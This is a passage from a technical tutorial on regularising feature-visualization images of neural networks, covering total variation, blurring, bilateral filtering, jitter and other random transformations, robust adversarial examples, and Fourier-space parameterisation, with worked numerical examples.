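Absolute differences give the edge and the ramp the same penalty, but squared differences give the ramp only a seventh of the edge's penalty, so the search can lower the squared penalty by spreading an edge over several pixels. The edge's squared penalty is also 14 times that of the faint stripes, compared with 1.4 times under absolute differences. Squared differences therefore penalise real edges far more than faint noise, which is the opposite of what a practitioner wants.

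Both formulas depend only on differences between neighbouring pixels, so they penalise the edges in a finely striped shirt as much as noise with the same differences. If a unit detects fine fur or fabric, a strong penalty will push its image towards a coarser pattern, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the unit responds most strongly to coarse patterns.

Absolute differences look like the better choice on this row, but Mahendran and Vedaldi got isolated spikes when they used them ($\beta = 1$) to reconstruct images from a network's activations. They connect the spikes to layers that sample only some positions. Suppose the activations depend on one pixel, which must be 1, and not on its surroundings, which are 0. If we count horizontal and vertical differences separately, the lone pixel has a penalty of 4 whether the differences are absolute or squared. Raising its four neighbours to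 ¼ increases the absolute penalty to 6 but lowers the squared penalty to 3, so only the squared penalty spreads the spike out.

In Mahendran and Vedaldi's follow-up, exponents of 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but gave blurrier images than $\beta = 1$. Exponents below 1 match the differences in real photographs more closely but make the spikes worse.

Standard TV is also awkward to optimise because the slope of $|d|$ jumps from −1 to +1 at $d = 0$, so the penalty has no derivative wherever the image is flat. Baust and colleagues describe getting round this by adding a small constant to the denominator of the derivative or by using a more elaborate solver.

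TV is based on the assumption that images consist of flat patches with sharp borders. *Total Deep Variation for Linear Inverse Problems* (2020) argues that hand-designed penalties like this capture only part of the complexity of natural images, and replaces the TV formula with a trained network.

### Blurring after each step

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights fall off with distance $d$ as $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels. Blurring after every gradient step gives

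$$x_{t+1} = G_\sigma * \left(x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}\right),$$

where $G_\sigma *$ stands for the weighted averaging. Nguyen and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 pixels, reduced the decay $\gamma$ to 0.001, and set the fifth of the pixels with the smallest values to zero. Yosinski and colleagues also combined blurring with zeroing, and, as Mahendran and Vedaldi describe, the pixels they zeroed included those with little effect on the activation.

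A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ pixels multiplies a wave of angular frequency $\omega$, in radians per pixel, by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. The finest wave changes sign at every pixel and has $\omega = \pi$. A blur of width 1 keeps about 0.7% of this wave and 93% of a wave with one-eighth of its frequency.

Blurring is closely related to the L2 penalty. When $\sigma\omega$ is small,

$$e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2} \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\omega^2.$$

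Now consider the penalty $R = \sum_\omega \omega^2|a_\omega|^2$, where $a_\omega$ is the amplitude of each wave. Its contribution to a gradient step multiplies $a_\omega$ by $1 - 2\epsilon\lambda\omega^2$. The two factors agree when

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{4\epsilon}.$$

To first order, blurring is an L2 penalty that weights each wave by its frequency squared. *Feature Visualization* calls this a frequency-scaled L2 penalty. For slow waves, the penalty $R$ is also the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, the form Baust and colleagues give. Blurring therefore softens edges, which is also the main weakness of $\beta = 2$.

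The approximation fails at the finest frequencies. With $\sigma = 1$, the blur multiplies the slower wave by 0.926 and the penalty multiplies it by 0.923, but for the finest wave the factors are 0.007 and −3.9. An explicit penalty of this strength would flip the sign of the finest wave and almost quadruple its amplitude at every step, whereas the blur shrinks it. Baust and colleagues recommend filtering partly because it is numerically stable.

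Even a light blur has a strong effect when applied at every step, because each step blurs the results of all earlier steps again. Suppose the gradient adds the same amount to each of the two waves at every step. With $\sigma = 1$, the slower wave settles at about 12.5 times the amount added in one step, and the finest settles at 0.7% of that amount. Blurring the gradient instead of the image smooths each contribution only once, so it restrains high frequencies much less.

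Because $\lambda = \sigma^2/(4\epsilon)$, reducing the step size also strengthens the regularisation if the blur stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues saw this when they lowered the learning rate, kept the same decay and blurred slightly more. Many classes never reached 99% confidence, although some images became clearer.

### Filtering that preserves edges

Tyka's bilateral filter takes the place of the Gaussian blur in the loop. It averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness. For a pixel at position $p$, the standard formula is

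$$x'_p = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_q e^{-\|p-q\|^2/2\sigma_s^2}\; e^{-(x_p-x_q)^2/2\sigma_r^2}\; x_q,$$

where $q$ runs over the surrounding positions and $W_p$ is the sum of the weights. The first factor is the Gaussian blur. The second reduces the weight of any pixel whose brightness differs by much more than $\sigma_r$.

On the same eight-pixel rows, with $\sigma_s = 1$, $\sigma_r = 0.2$ and a window of three pixels, the filter leaves the sharp edge almost unchanged, because the brightness across it differs by 1 and the second factor is about 0.000004. A Gaussian blur with the same window would reduce the jump from 1 to 0.45. In the faint stripes, neighbours differ by only 0.1 and the second factor is 0.88, so one pass of the filter reduces their contrast from 0.1 to about 0.003.

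But the full-contrast stripes also survive, since their neighbouring pixels differ by as much as the two sides of the edge. The filter separates low contrast from high contrast, which only roughly corresponds to separating noise from edges. It works best when it starts early and runs often, because it can then remove gradually accumulating noise while the noise is still low in contrast.

The user also has to choose $\sigma_r$, an extra contrast setting that Baust and colleagues count as a drawback. *Feature Visualization* rates the filter as only slightly better than blurring.

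### Choosing the strength

The right $\lambda$ depends on the units of both $L$ and $R$, so a value from one program may be useless in another. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore rescale both terms. They divide TV by the number of pixels and by a typical difference between neighbours, so that a reasonable image scores around 1. For activation maximisation, they divide the activation by the highest value the unit reached on ImageNet's validation photographs and by the area of the image that can affect it. They could then use the same defaults, including $\beta = 2$, for different networks.

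The next step is to vary the penalty's strength by factors of ten and look at the results. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed photographs from a version of AlexNet, raising the weight of the squared-difference penalty from 0.5 to 5 and then 50. For the first layer, the average reconstruction error rose from 10% to 20% and then 41%. For the last layer, it rose only from 5.3% to 5.9% and then 8.5%. Early layers retain fine detail that the penalty removes, while the deepest layers have already discarded much of it. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on 0.5 for early layers, 5 for middle layers and 50 for late ones.

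They judged the pictures as well as the errors, because a low error does not guarantee a readable image. With a much weaker penalty, their reconstructions still matched the activations very accurately but barely resembled natural images. Too strong a penalty washes out the picture and softens its edges, and in activation maximisation it can also keep the activation low. Recording the activation alongside the image helps to identify this problem, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues when their images did not reach 99% confidence.

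Mahendran and Vedaldi also asked 13 people unfamiliar with this research to compare reconstructions from four AlexNet layers. Participants saw pairs of images made with two of three settings (no regularisation, weak or strong) and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. Some regularisation always beat none, and for very deep layers participants clearly favoured the strong setting. This supports the idea that smoothing makes images easier to understand, but participants did not judge whether the images represented the network correctly. Activation maximisation also has no target to match, so the penalty influences what appears more than it does in these reconstructions of photographs.

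Some reconstructions contained large green areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute these to the networks rather than the penalty, because the penalty treats all colour channels equally. The penalty could still explain a missing texture, because it suppresses high frequencies.

### Relaxing the penalty during the run

A fixed smoothing strength forces a compromise between suppressing noise at the start and allowing edges at the end. Many practitioners therefore start with heavy smoothing and reduce it as optimisation proceeds. Only broad shapes can survive the heavy smoothing, and weaker smoothing then allows their outlines to sharpen. The order matters because gradient ascent finds only a local maximum, and the early steps help determine which one.

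*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) alternates between a step that raises the activation and a step that replaces the image with a nearby one of lower total variation. The first three phases last 150 iterations each and use $\lambda$ values of 0.001, 0.08 and 2. $\lambda$ sets how closely the smoothed image must follow the original, so the smoothing weakens with each of these phases. By the end of the third phase, the image often contains a single centred object, and the remaining phases mostly sharpen it.

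*The Mind's Eye* (2021) instead reduces the blur width, the strength of a separate denoising step and the learning rate linearly. The user chooses the starting and final values. Noise can return if low final values make the smoothing too weak while the search is still running.

### Total variation in recent work

TV is still used, usually alongside other regularisers. *SALVE* uses standard TV, and its image for a "golf ball" SAE feature develops from noise into round shapes with a dimpled texture. However, *SALVE* applies an L2 penalty and random transformations at the same time, so it is unclear how much TV contributed to this result. TV has not helped in every test on such features.

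*Hypersolid* (Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo, 2026) used TV to reconstruct images from the representations of a network trained without labels. It gave the sum of absolute differences a weight of 2 and applied a blur of width 0.5 every 50 steps. The optimisation ran for 4,000 steps at each of five resolutions, so there were 80 blurs per resolution.

That weight of 2 is hard to reuse in other work. In a 224 × 224 image, an average difference of only 0.01 between neighbouring pixels would sum to about 1,000 per colour channel, giving a penalty of 2,000. The cosine distance they were minimising can't exceed 2. Taken literally, the formula would make the TV penalty overwhelm that distance, so their program probably averages the differences instead of summing them. Anyone reusing a published weight needs to know whether the differences were summed or averaged, because for an image of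 this size the choice changes the penalty by a factor of at least 50,000.

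## Jitter and other random transformations

A penalty on high frequencies suppresses fine fur as well as fine noise. Random transformations instead target how much the activation depends on the exact position, size and angle of the image. A classifier has to recognise a dog wherever it stands in a photograph, so a pattern that the network uses on photographs should keep most of its effect after a small shift. By contrast, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) note in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples made with standard methods often stop working after minor transformations.

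*Feature Visualization* introduces the term transformation robustness for a regulariser based on this difference.

### Averaging over transformations

In symbols, the search maximises the average activation over random transformations:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[L(\tau(x))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the range from which the program draws each transformation $\tau$. Suppose a noisy image has an activation of 50 in its original position and 2 after a shift of one pixel in any of the eight directions. Its average over the nine positions is about 7.3. A smoother image with an activation of 20 in every position has a much higher average.

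Computing the full average would take too long, so the program draws one transformation $\tau_t$ at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial L(\tau_t(x_t))}{\partial x_t}.$$

Backpropagation runs through the transformation as well as the network. If the program moved the image three pixels to the right, the gradient moves three pixels to the left before it changes the image. A single step can still strengthen a pattern that raises the activation at only one alignment, but steps at other alignments will add little to it or weaken it. Mahendran and Vedaldi write jitter as an average over shifts and draw a new shift at every step.

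This regulariser has no $\lambda$. Its strength depends on how far the transformations range.

### The sequence used in 2017

For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the program applied these operations in order at every step:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
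4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The five scales and eleven angles make 55 combinations. Over a run of 2,560 steps, each combination comes up about 47 times, nearly always with different shifts.

Other implementations vary the details. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* keeps a canvas of 272 × 272 pixels and at each step optimises a random 227 × 227 region of it, which allows 46 positions in each direction. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019), which visualizes networks that outline tumours in brain scans, also optimises a different window each time and rotates the image slightly. For its SAE features, *SALVE* pads the image with 16 pixels of mid-grey, shifts it by 8 pixels, rescales and rotates it, and cuts out the central 224 × 224 pixels. Random crops and added noise are also random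 transformations, and they are the only two that Fel and colleagues use with the method that fixes every wave's magnitude.

### Shifts and a single neuron

A simplified case shows how jitter can suppress noise. Take one row of pixels and a linear neuron at a fixed position, with activation $L(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k$. If the image moves $s$ pixels to the right, pixel $k$ meets the weight $w_{k+s}$. The average activation over $N$ neighbouring shifts is then

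$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=0}^{N-1} L(\tau_s(x)) = \sum_k \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=0}^{N-1} w_{k+s}\Big)x_k.$$

The search therefore behaves as if each weight were the average of $N$ neighbouring weights, which amounts to blurring the gradient.

If the weights follow the finest wave, +1, −1, +1, −1, then with two shifts each average contains one +1 and one −1, and the wave disappears. With three shifts, one value is left over and the wave keeps a third of its strength. With $N$ shifts, the wave falls to zero if $N$ is even and to $1/N$ of its strength if $N$ is odd. A program that allows shifts of up to $d$ pixels in either direction has $N = 2d+1$, which is always odd, so a jitter of one pixel leaves a third of the wave and a jitter of eight pixels leaves a seventeenth.

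A small jitter weakens slower waves much less. A wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 95% of its strength with three shifts. But with 17 shifts, 16 of the values cancel and only a seventeenth of its strength is left, the same as for the finest wave. Strong jitter therefore removes both noise and fairly broad patterns from the image of a single neuron.

Neurons in real networks are not linear. A deep neuron may respond to an eye at many positions in its receptive field, so its activation stays high as jitter shifts the image, whereas a linear neuron's response would average out. Unlike blurring the gradient, jitter favours patterns that still activate the neuron when shifted.

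### Shifts and a whole channel

In a layer with a stride of 1, jitter has almost no effect on an objective that sums a channel over all positions, as the objective did for most of the 2017 images. Shifting the image shifts the activations too, so their sum stays the same except for changes at the edges. If the channel detects fine stripes, the stripes score equally well after every shift, and so would any noise that activates the channel at every position.

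Jitter can remove a pattern tied to the grid of a strided layer. In the earlier example, a kernel of size 3 with a stride of 2 gave the interior pixels gradients of 2, 1, 2, 1. After a shift of one pixel, the same pixels receive 1, 2, 1, 2. The average over both positions is 1.5 everywhere, which removes the pattern. Averaging over three consecutive positions gives alternating values of 5/3 and 4/3, so a third of the original difference remains.

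This is again a simplification, since it assumes the same gradient from every output and ignores max pooling. It is consistent with Mahendran and Vedaldi's explanation that jitter makes up for the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers by interpolating between pixels in the backward pass.

The cancellation also takes time, because the program draws shifts at random instead of going through them in turn. With a stride of 2, each step pushes the grid pattern in one of two opposite directions. After $n$ random steps, the remaining pattern is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as strong as $n$ steps at a fixed position would produce, which is 22% after 20 steps and 2% after 2,560.

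Short runs may therefore keep some of the grid. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) visualized networks that control agents, using 20 steps per image. Of the weak regularisers it tried, Gaussian blur combined with random scaling and jitter worked best, but some high-frequency patterns from the strided convolutions remained, possibly because there were so few steps.

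### Scaling, rotation and added noise

Rescaling an image misaligns its fine patterns with the network's weights. At a scale of 1.05, the finest wave has a period of 2.1 pixels instead of 2. After ten cycles it has shifted by a whole pixel, so it is bright where it used to be dark. Its contributions to a linear neuron with a wide window will therefore partly cancel.

Rotation moves different parts of the image by different amounts. At 5 degrees, a point 100 pixels from the centre moves by almost 9 pixels while the centre stays still, so the image has no single alignment with the grid. Rotation and scaling also require pixel values at positions between the original pixels, which the program usually gets by averaging neighbours. Halfway between pixels with values of +1 and −1, the average is 0, so each rotation or scaling slightly blurs the finest detail.

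Added noise works differently again. It has no effect on the average activation of a linear neuron, because positive and negative changes cancel. For a smooth objective and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel value,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+n)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The second derivatives measure how sharply the activation curves. They are strongly negative at the top of a narrow peak, so noise lowers the average activation there more than on a broad peak, which favours images on broader peaks. Fel and colleagues add noise drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, which gives $\sigma^2 \approx 0.0033$.

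### How the images change

Reports of the effect rely mostly on visual inspection. With jitter, Mahendran and Vedaldi got larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's "tree frog" output. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* credits jitter and slight rotation with greatly reducing high-frequency noise, although it also used total variation and a limit on the L2 norm. According to *Feature Visualization*, even small transformations seem very effective, especially when combined with a general regulariser for high frequencies. This fits the channel case, where jitter does not remove noise that is independent of the grid.

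*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* found that jitter often gave crisp images but did not remove unnatural colours or repeated fragments that do not form a coherent whole. Small shifts do not penalise repetition. If one eye activates a channel, a second eye 50 pixels away activates it again, and both still do so after a shift of 16 pixels. Blurring produced more global structure, and the paper concluded that, when combined with jitter, a Gaussian blur whose width shrinks during the run works as well as total variation.

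*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* varied the strength of the transformations, which makes its comparison more informative. It used four levels on units from a diffusion model and increased jitter, rotation and scaling together:

| Level | Jitter (pixels) | Rotation | Scale | Result for raw channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none | Dense, repeating high-frequency artefacts |
| 1 | 1 | 5° | 1.1 | Fewer artefacts, structure preserved |
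| 2 | 8 | 15° | 1.2 | Structure washed out |
| 3 | 16 | 45° | 1.8 | Structure washed out |

Large rotations can remove structure from the visualization. If a unit responds only to vertical lines, no line can keep it active across a 45-degree range of rotations, and the best compromise may be a shape that represents the unit badly. A transformation is safe only if the unit tolerates it, which the researcher often doesn't know in advance.

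By contrast, strong transformations improved the visualization of one SAE feature from the same model. They changed it from a muddy image resembling a crowd to a clear, cable-like structure, which also matched the real images that activate the feature. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* kept level 1 as its default but notes that stronger transformations can bring out other facets of a feature. The default would have been misleading for this feature, and only the comparison with dataset examples showed which image to prefer.

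### The cost in activation

Transformations lower the activation that the search can reach, because the objective is an average over transformed images, which can't exceed the highest activation of any single image. Fel and colleagues measured the size of this drop on FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts patches of different sizes. They ran the 2017 method, which optimises the strengths of the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels, with and without transformations.

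Removing the transformations raised the average logit of the target class from 3.22 to 12.4. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the generated images with real ones, worsened from 259.0 to 312.5.

FID relies on a separate classifier, Inception v3, which turns each image, generated or real, into a list of activations from one of its last layers. The method then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ of these lists and by their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the activations vary together, and computes

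$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

If there were only one activation, this would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, means of 3 and 5 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 would give 4 + 1 = 5. Identical sets score 0. Fel and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet's validation set as the real images and cropped each visualization from 512 × 512 pixels to the central 299 × 299.

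Removing the transformations worsened a second measure as well as FID. The distance between the visualizations and photographs of the same class, measured in a network's intermediate layers, grew from 673.3 to 735.9. Removing the random crops and then the noise from the paper's own fixed-magnitude method also increased activation but made the visualizations less realistic.

A researcher who ranked visualizations by activation alone would therefore choose the less realistic image, which had the higher logit. The comparison doesn't show what produced the 9.2-point difference. Part of it probably came from noise that worked at only one alignment, and part may have come from real features that FlexiViT recognises only within a narrow range of sizes or positions. FID can't separate these because it compares the images with photographs using a different network, so it doesn't measure what FlexiViT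 responds to.

The FID values are also very high in both cases. BigGAN scored 7.4 on its own test, and although the two tests aren't strictly comparable, the gap is so large that transformed visualizations are almost certainly still far from photographs. Fel and colleagues removed all the transformations of the 2017 method together, so their result doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Weaker jitter in early layers

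Jitter interferes most with optimising a single neuron that has a small window. In AlexNet, a neuron in the first convolutional layer has a window of 11 × 11 pixels, and one in the fifth has a window of 163 × 163. If an 11-pixel pattern exactly fits a first-layer neuron's window and jitter moves the image by up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically, the pattern misses the window completely in about 60% of the steps. For a fifth-layer neuron, even a 16-pixel shift is only about a tenth of the window's width.

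Longon (2025) ran into this problem in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*. ResNet18 is a small convolutional classifier in which each block adds its input to its output. Longon looked for channels that combine a small version of a feature from the input with a larger version computed inside the block. The test compared the activation of each channel's central neuron for two visualizations, one made for the block's input and one for its output before the addition. A channel passed only if, among other conditions, the first activation was between two-thirds and one and a half times the second. A visualization that failed to activate its own neuron properly could therefore change the result.

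With strong jitter, the finished images did not reliably activate the centre neuron strongly, so Longon used no jitter for two early blocks (1.1 and 2.0), a limit of 4 pixels for the pre-addition output of block 2.1 and all of block 3.0, and the usual limit of 16 for the remaining blocks. The second shift in the sequence was always half the first. The other transformations were unchanged from 2017. Longon accepted that the images would be somewhat harder to interpret in exchange for more accurate activations.

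Mahendran and Vedaldi had already tied jitter to depth by setting the number of possible shifts in each direction to a quarter of the layer's stride, measured in image pixels. In AlexNet, that stride grows from 4 in the first layer to 32 in the last ones, so the number of possible shifts grows from one, which means no jitter, to eight. Eight neighbouring shifts cancel any grid pattern that repeats every 2, 4 or 8 pixels. In the linear case, they leave 64% of a wave with a 16-pixel cycle, but such a wave looks less like noise. The largest shift under this rule is 7 pixels, less than half of the 16 used in 2017.

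When they reconstructed photographs from activations, they also turned off jitter at the end and ran another 50 steps at a tenth of the learning rate. This slightly reduced the reconstruction error without visibly changing the result. They didn't do this for activation maximisation, where a final stage without jitter could in principle let alignment-dependent noise return.

### Adversarial patterns that survive transformations

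The case for random transformations assumes that meaningless patterns are fragile. Attackers can make them robust by optimising the same kind of average. Athalye and colleagues call their version Expectation Over Transformation. They start from a photograph and a wrong target class $y_t$ and look for the altered image $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\log P(y_t\mid\tau(x')) - \lambda\, d(\tau(x'),\tau(x))\big],$$

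where $d$ measures how different the altered and original photographs look after the same transformation. The first term is the objective of transformation robustness, with the log-probability of the target class as the activation.

They applied the method to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class, and attacked the classifier Inception v3. The transformations went well beyond those of 2017 and included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, scales from 0.9 to 1.4, changes in brightness, added noise, and any shift that kept the picture in view. They then tested each altered photograph under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier chose the target class in 96.4% of them and the correct class in 0.9%. Many of the adversarial changes were invisible to a person, and the original object was still recognisable when they were noticeable.

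The patterns can survive printing on an object. Athalye and colleagues optimised the surface colours of a model turtle under simulated changes in viewpoint, lighting and printing error, then 3D-printed it. In 100 photographs from a wide range of viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

A high activation under random transformations therefore doesn't prove that an image is meaningful. But the term $\lambda d$ in these experiments favoured patterns that people would not notice. Feature visualization has no such term, so optimisation can produce either visible shapes or hidden patterns, and the experiments don't show how often it would produce the hidden ones. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the photograph, which suggests that transformations make patterns harder to hide. If the range is wide enough, no change will work.

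Fel and colleagues say it is common knowledge that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations. But they report that the 2017 method fails on modern architectures no matter how many transformations they add, because high frequencies eventually get into the image.

When the classifier did not label the turtle "rifle", it often gave a related label, most commonly "revolver", then "holster" and "assault rifle". Similarly, a baseball altered to pass as an espresso was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". The patterns seem to have activated features that related classes share, even though a person would see nothing resembling a gun in the turtle.

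## Optimising in Fourier space instead of pixel space

Penalties change the objective, and random transformations change the image that enters the network. *Feature Visualization* also changes the variables being optimised, from pixel values to the image's Fourier coefficients. It scales these coefficients so that low frequencies grow faster than high ones.

Fel and colleagues write the resulting image as

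$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, and $z$ holds one adjustable complex number per wave, which sets that wave's magnitude and phase. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each number in $z$ by its own weight in $w$. The weights stay fixed during the run and are smaller for higher frequencies. The usual choice is $w = 1/f$, with $f$ in cycles per image. This is the default in Lucent, a PyTorch version of the 2017 software.

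The weights are based on typical photographs, in which the power of a wave falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so its magnitude falls roughly as $1/f$. With these weights, a photograph has $z$ values of about the same size at every frequency. If the correlation between neighbouring pixels is the same all over the image, the $z$ values are also nearly uncorrelated, unlike neighbouring pixels. Olah and colleagues recommend coordinates with these two properties as a good first guess for making optimisation easier.

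### Decorrelating the colours

The Fourier transform treats each colour channel separately, so it doesn't remove the correlation between colours. In photographs, a pixel with a lot of red usually has a lot of green too. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations on the training set and removed them with a Cholesky decomposition, which factors the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the colours as $CC^{\top}$, where $C$ is triangular. The program stores three uncorrelated channels $u$ and computes the real colours as $Cu$.

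Suppose red and green each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then

$$\text{red} = u_1, \qquad \text{green} = 0.9\,u_1 + 0.44\,u_2.$$

A plain gradient step on $u$ changes the colours by $\epsilon\,\Sigma g$, where $g$ is the ordinary gradient for red and green. If $g = (1, 1)$, both colours rise by $1.9\epsilon$, but if $g = (1, -1)$, red rises by only $0.1\epsilon$ and green falls by the same amount. The search therefore changes brightness 19 times as fast as it changes the contrast between red and green.

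*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* shows what can happen when the colour channels stay independent. It maximised the predicted response of the brain's face area with a 64 × 64 Fourier parameterisation, once in greyscale and once in colour. The colour run reached a similar response, but pink and teal tints and a fine texture covered the face. The paper attributes this to the colour run having three times as many variables. It compared colour only with greyscale, so we don't know how much decorrelating the channels would have helped. In greyscale, starting at a low resolution and increasing it was not obviously better than staying at 64 × 64.

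### The procedure with the 2017 settings

Olah and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each variable, with a learning rate of 0.05 and 2,560 steps. In outline:

```
for each wave of frequency f, in three stored channels:
    z[f] = small random complex number
    w[f] = 1 / f
repeat 2,560 times:
    u = inverse_fourier(w * z)      # three uncorrelated channels
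    x = sigmoid(C * u)              # red, green and blue, between 0 and 1
    t = new random transformation
    g = gradient of L(t(x)) with respect to z
    z = adam_step(z, g, learning_rate = 0.05)
return x
```

The weight $1/f$ would be infinite at $f = 0$, the frequency that sets the average colour, so a program has to cap it there. Lucent uses the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-v})$, to keep colours within the valid range.

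The weights also affect the starting image. If every $z$ value starts at a similar random size, the slow waves dominate and the first image looks like soft clouds instead of static. This effect probably matters little with Adam, because Lucent draws the starting values with a standard deviation of 0.01, and one step at the 2017 learning rate can move a value by five times that.

### How far each wave moves

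To see the effect of $w$, leave out the colours and the sigmoid. Let $a_f = w_f z_f$ be the strength of a wave in the image and $g_f$ the gradient with respect to $a_f$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z_f$ is $w_f g_f$. A plain gradient step then changes the image by

$$\Delta a_f = w_f\,\Delta z_f = w_f\,(\epsilon\, w_f g_f) = \epsilon\, w_f^2\, g_f.$$

The weight scales both the parameter's gradient and its effect on the image, so with $w = 1/f$ the change is proportional to $1/f^2$. In an image 224 pixels wide, horizontal waves range from 1 to 112 cycles. If the gradient is the same at both ends of that range, the 1-cycle wave changes 112² = 12,544 times as much as the 112-cycle wave.

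Adam divides a running average of each variable's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size. Under a steady push, $z_f$ therefore moves by about the learning rate, however strong the push is. One of the two weights cancels:

$$|\Delta a_f| \approx 0.05\, w_f = \frac{0.05}{f}.$$

The ratio of step sizes between 1 and 112 cycles is now only 112. This is approximate because a gradient that keeps changing sign averages out and gives a smaller step.

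Adam is a poor choice for optimising pixels directly. Its first step uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes every pixel by the same amount. This is the steepest direction if step size is measured by the largest change to any single pixel. In a comparison plotted by Olah and colleagues, this direction contained more high frequencies than the ordinary gradient, and the decorrelated direction contained fewer.

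### Blurring or normalising the gradient

Rescaling the gradient has the same effect as changing the variables. A Gaussian blur multiplies each wave of the gradient by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, and a plain gradient step on $z$ changes the image in the same way if $w$ is the square root of this factor. The table compares step sizes for a 224-pixel image, assuming an equal gradient at every frequency and setting the step size of the slowest wave to 1.

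| Cycles per image | Plain step, $w = 1/f$ | Adam step, $w = 1/f$ | Blurred gradient, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 56 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.29 |
| 112 | 0.00008 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

At the finest frequency, the blur and the Adam step are about equally strong. But the blur affects 1 and 10 cycles almost equally, so it suppresses pixel-level noise without favouring large shapes over medium ones. For plain gradient steps, dividing by $f$, as in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, is equivalent to using $w = 1/\sqrt{f}$.

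Under a steady gradient, blurring the image stops the finest wave from growing, but blurring the gradient only slows its growth. If the gradient is blurred with $\sigma = 1$, the wave's amplitude after 1,000 steps is still 7.2 times what a single unblurred step would add.

*Feature Visualization* credits Øygard with introducing gradient blurring in 2015, but his released code blurs the image. In *deepdraw mixing classes*, a copy of his program for drawing two classes in one picture, each step adds the gradient to the image and then blurs the result. The blur width shrinks from 2.5 to 0.78 pixels over the first 190 steps and is about 0.3 at the end. His post *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) also describes blurring between steps, as a smoothness prior. Unless an earlier version worked differently, his method belongs with the image penalties.

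Mordvintsev did work on the gradient, in a 2016 notebook that a GitHub user later copied, izgzhen (2018), in *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. The notebook's reasoning is that blurring the image gives the low frequencies time to catch up but costs many steps, so it is quicker to boost the low frequencies of the gradient. Laplacian-pyramid gradient normalisation does this in three stages:

1. Blur the gradient, halve its resolution, enlarge it again and subtract it from the original. The difference is the finest band. Repeat on the smaller copy until there are four bands and a coarse remainder.
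2. Divide each band, and the remainder, by its root-mean-square value, so that all five have the same strength.
3. Enlarge them to full size, add them up and use the sum as the step.

If the finest band is 16 times as strong as the coarsest, the two come out equal. With this method, ten steps at each of three image sizes were enough for a smooth picture.

Each band covers roughly a doubling of frequency. The number of waves in a band grows as $f^2$, so bands of equal strength imply a power of about $1/f^2$ per wave, or a magnitude of $1/f$. An Adam step with $w = 1/f$ has the same profile. Olah and colleagues likewise describe the method as a kind of adaptive learning rate. One drawback is that the method also scales up bands that contain almost nothing but faint noise to full strength.

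### Regulariser or faster route

No weight is zero, so every image corresponds to exactly one set of $z$ values. The gradient with respect to $z$ is zero exactly where the gradient with respect to the image is zero. The parameterisation therefore neither adds nor removes optima, which is why Olah and colleagues call it preconditioning and doubt that it is really a regulariser.

A finite run can still end somewhere else, even if the objective has only one peak. Suppose each wave contributes $g a_f - \tfrac{1}{2}h a_f^2$ to the objective, which is highest at $a_f = g/h$. Starting from zero, plain steps with $w = 1/f$ cover this fraction of the distance to the peak in $t$ steps:

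$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon h}{f^2}\right)^{t}.$$

With $\epsilon h = 0.5$, the lowest-frequency wave gets 99.9% of the way to its final amplitude in ten steps. The wave with 112 cycles gets only about 10% of the way in 2,560 steps and would need about 115,000 to reach 99%. At high frequencies, stopping after $t$ steps gives nearly the same result as running to convergence with a penalty $\lambda\sum_f f^2|a_f|^2$, where $\lambda = 1/(2t\epsilon)$. In this example, the preconditioner therefore acts as a frequency-scaled L2 penalty that weakens with more steps.

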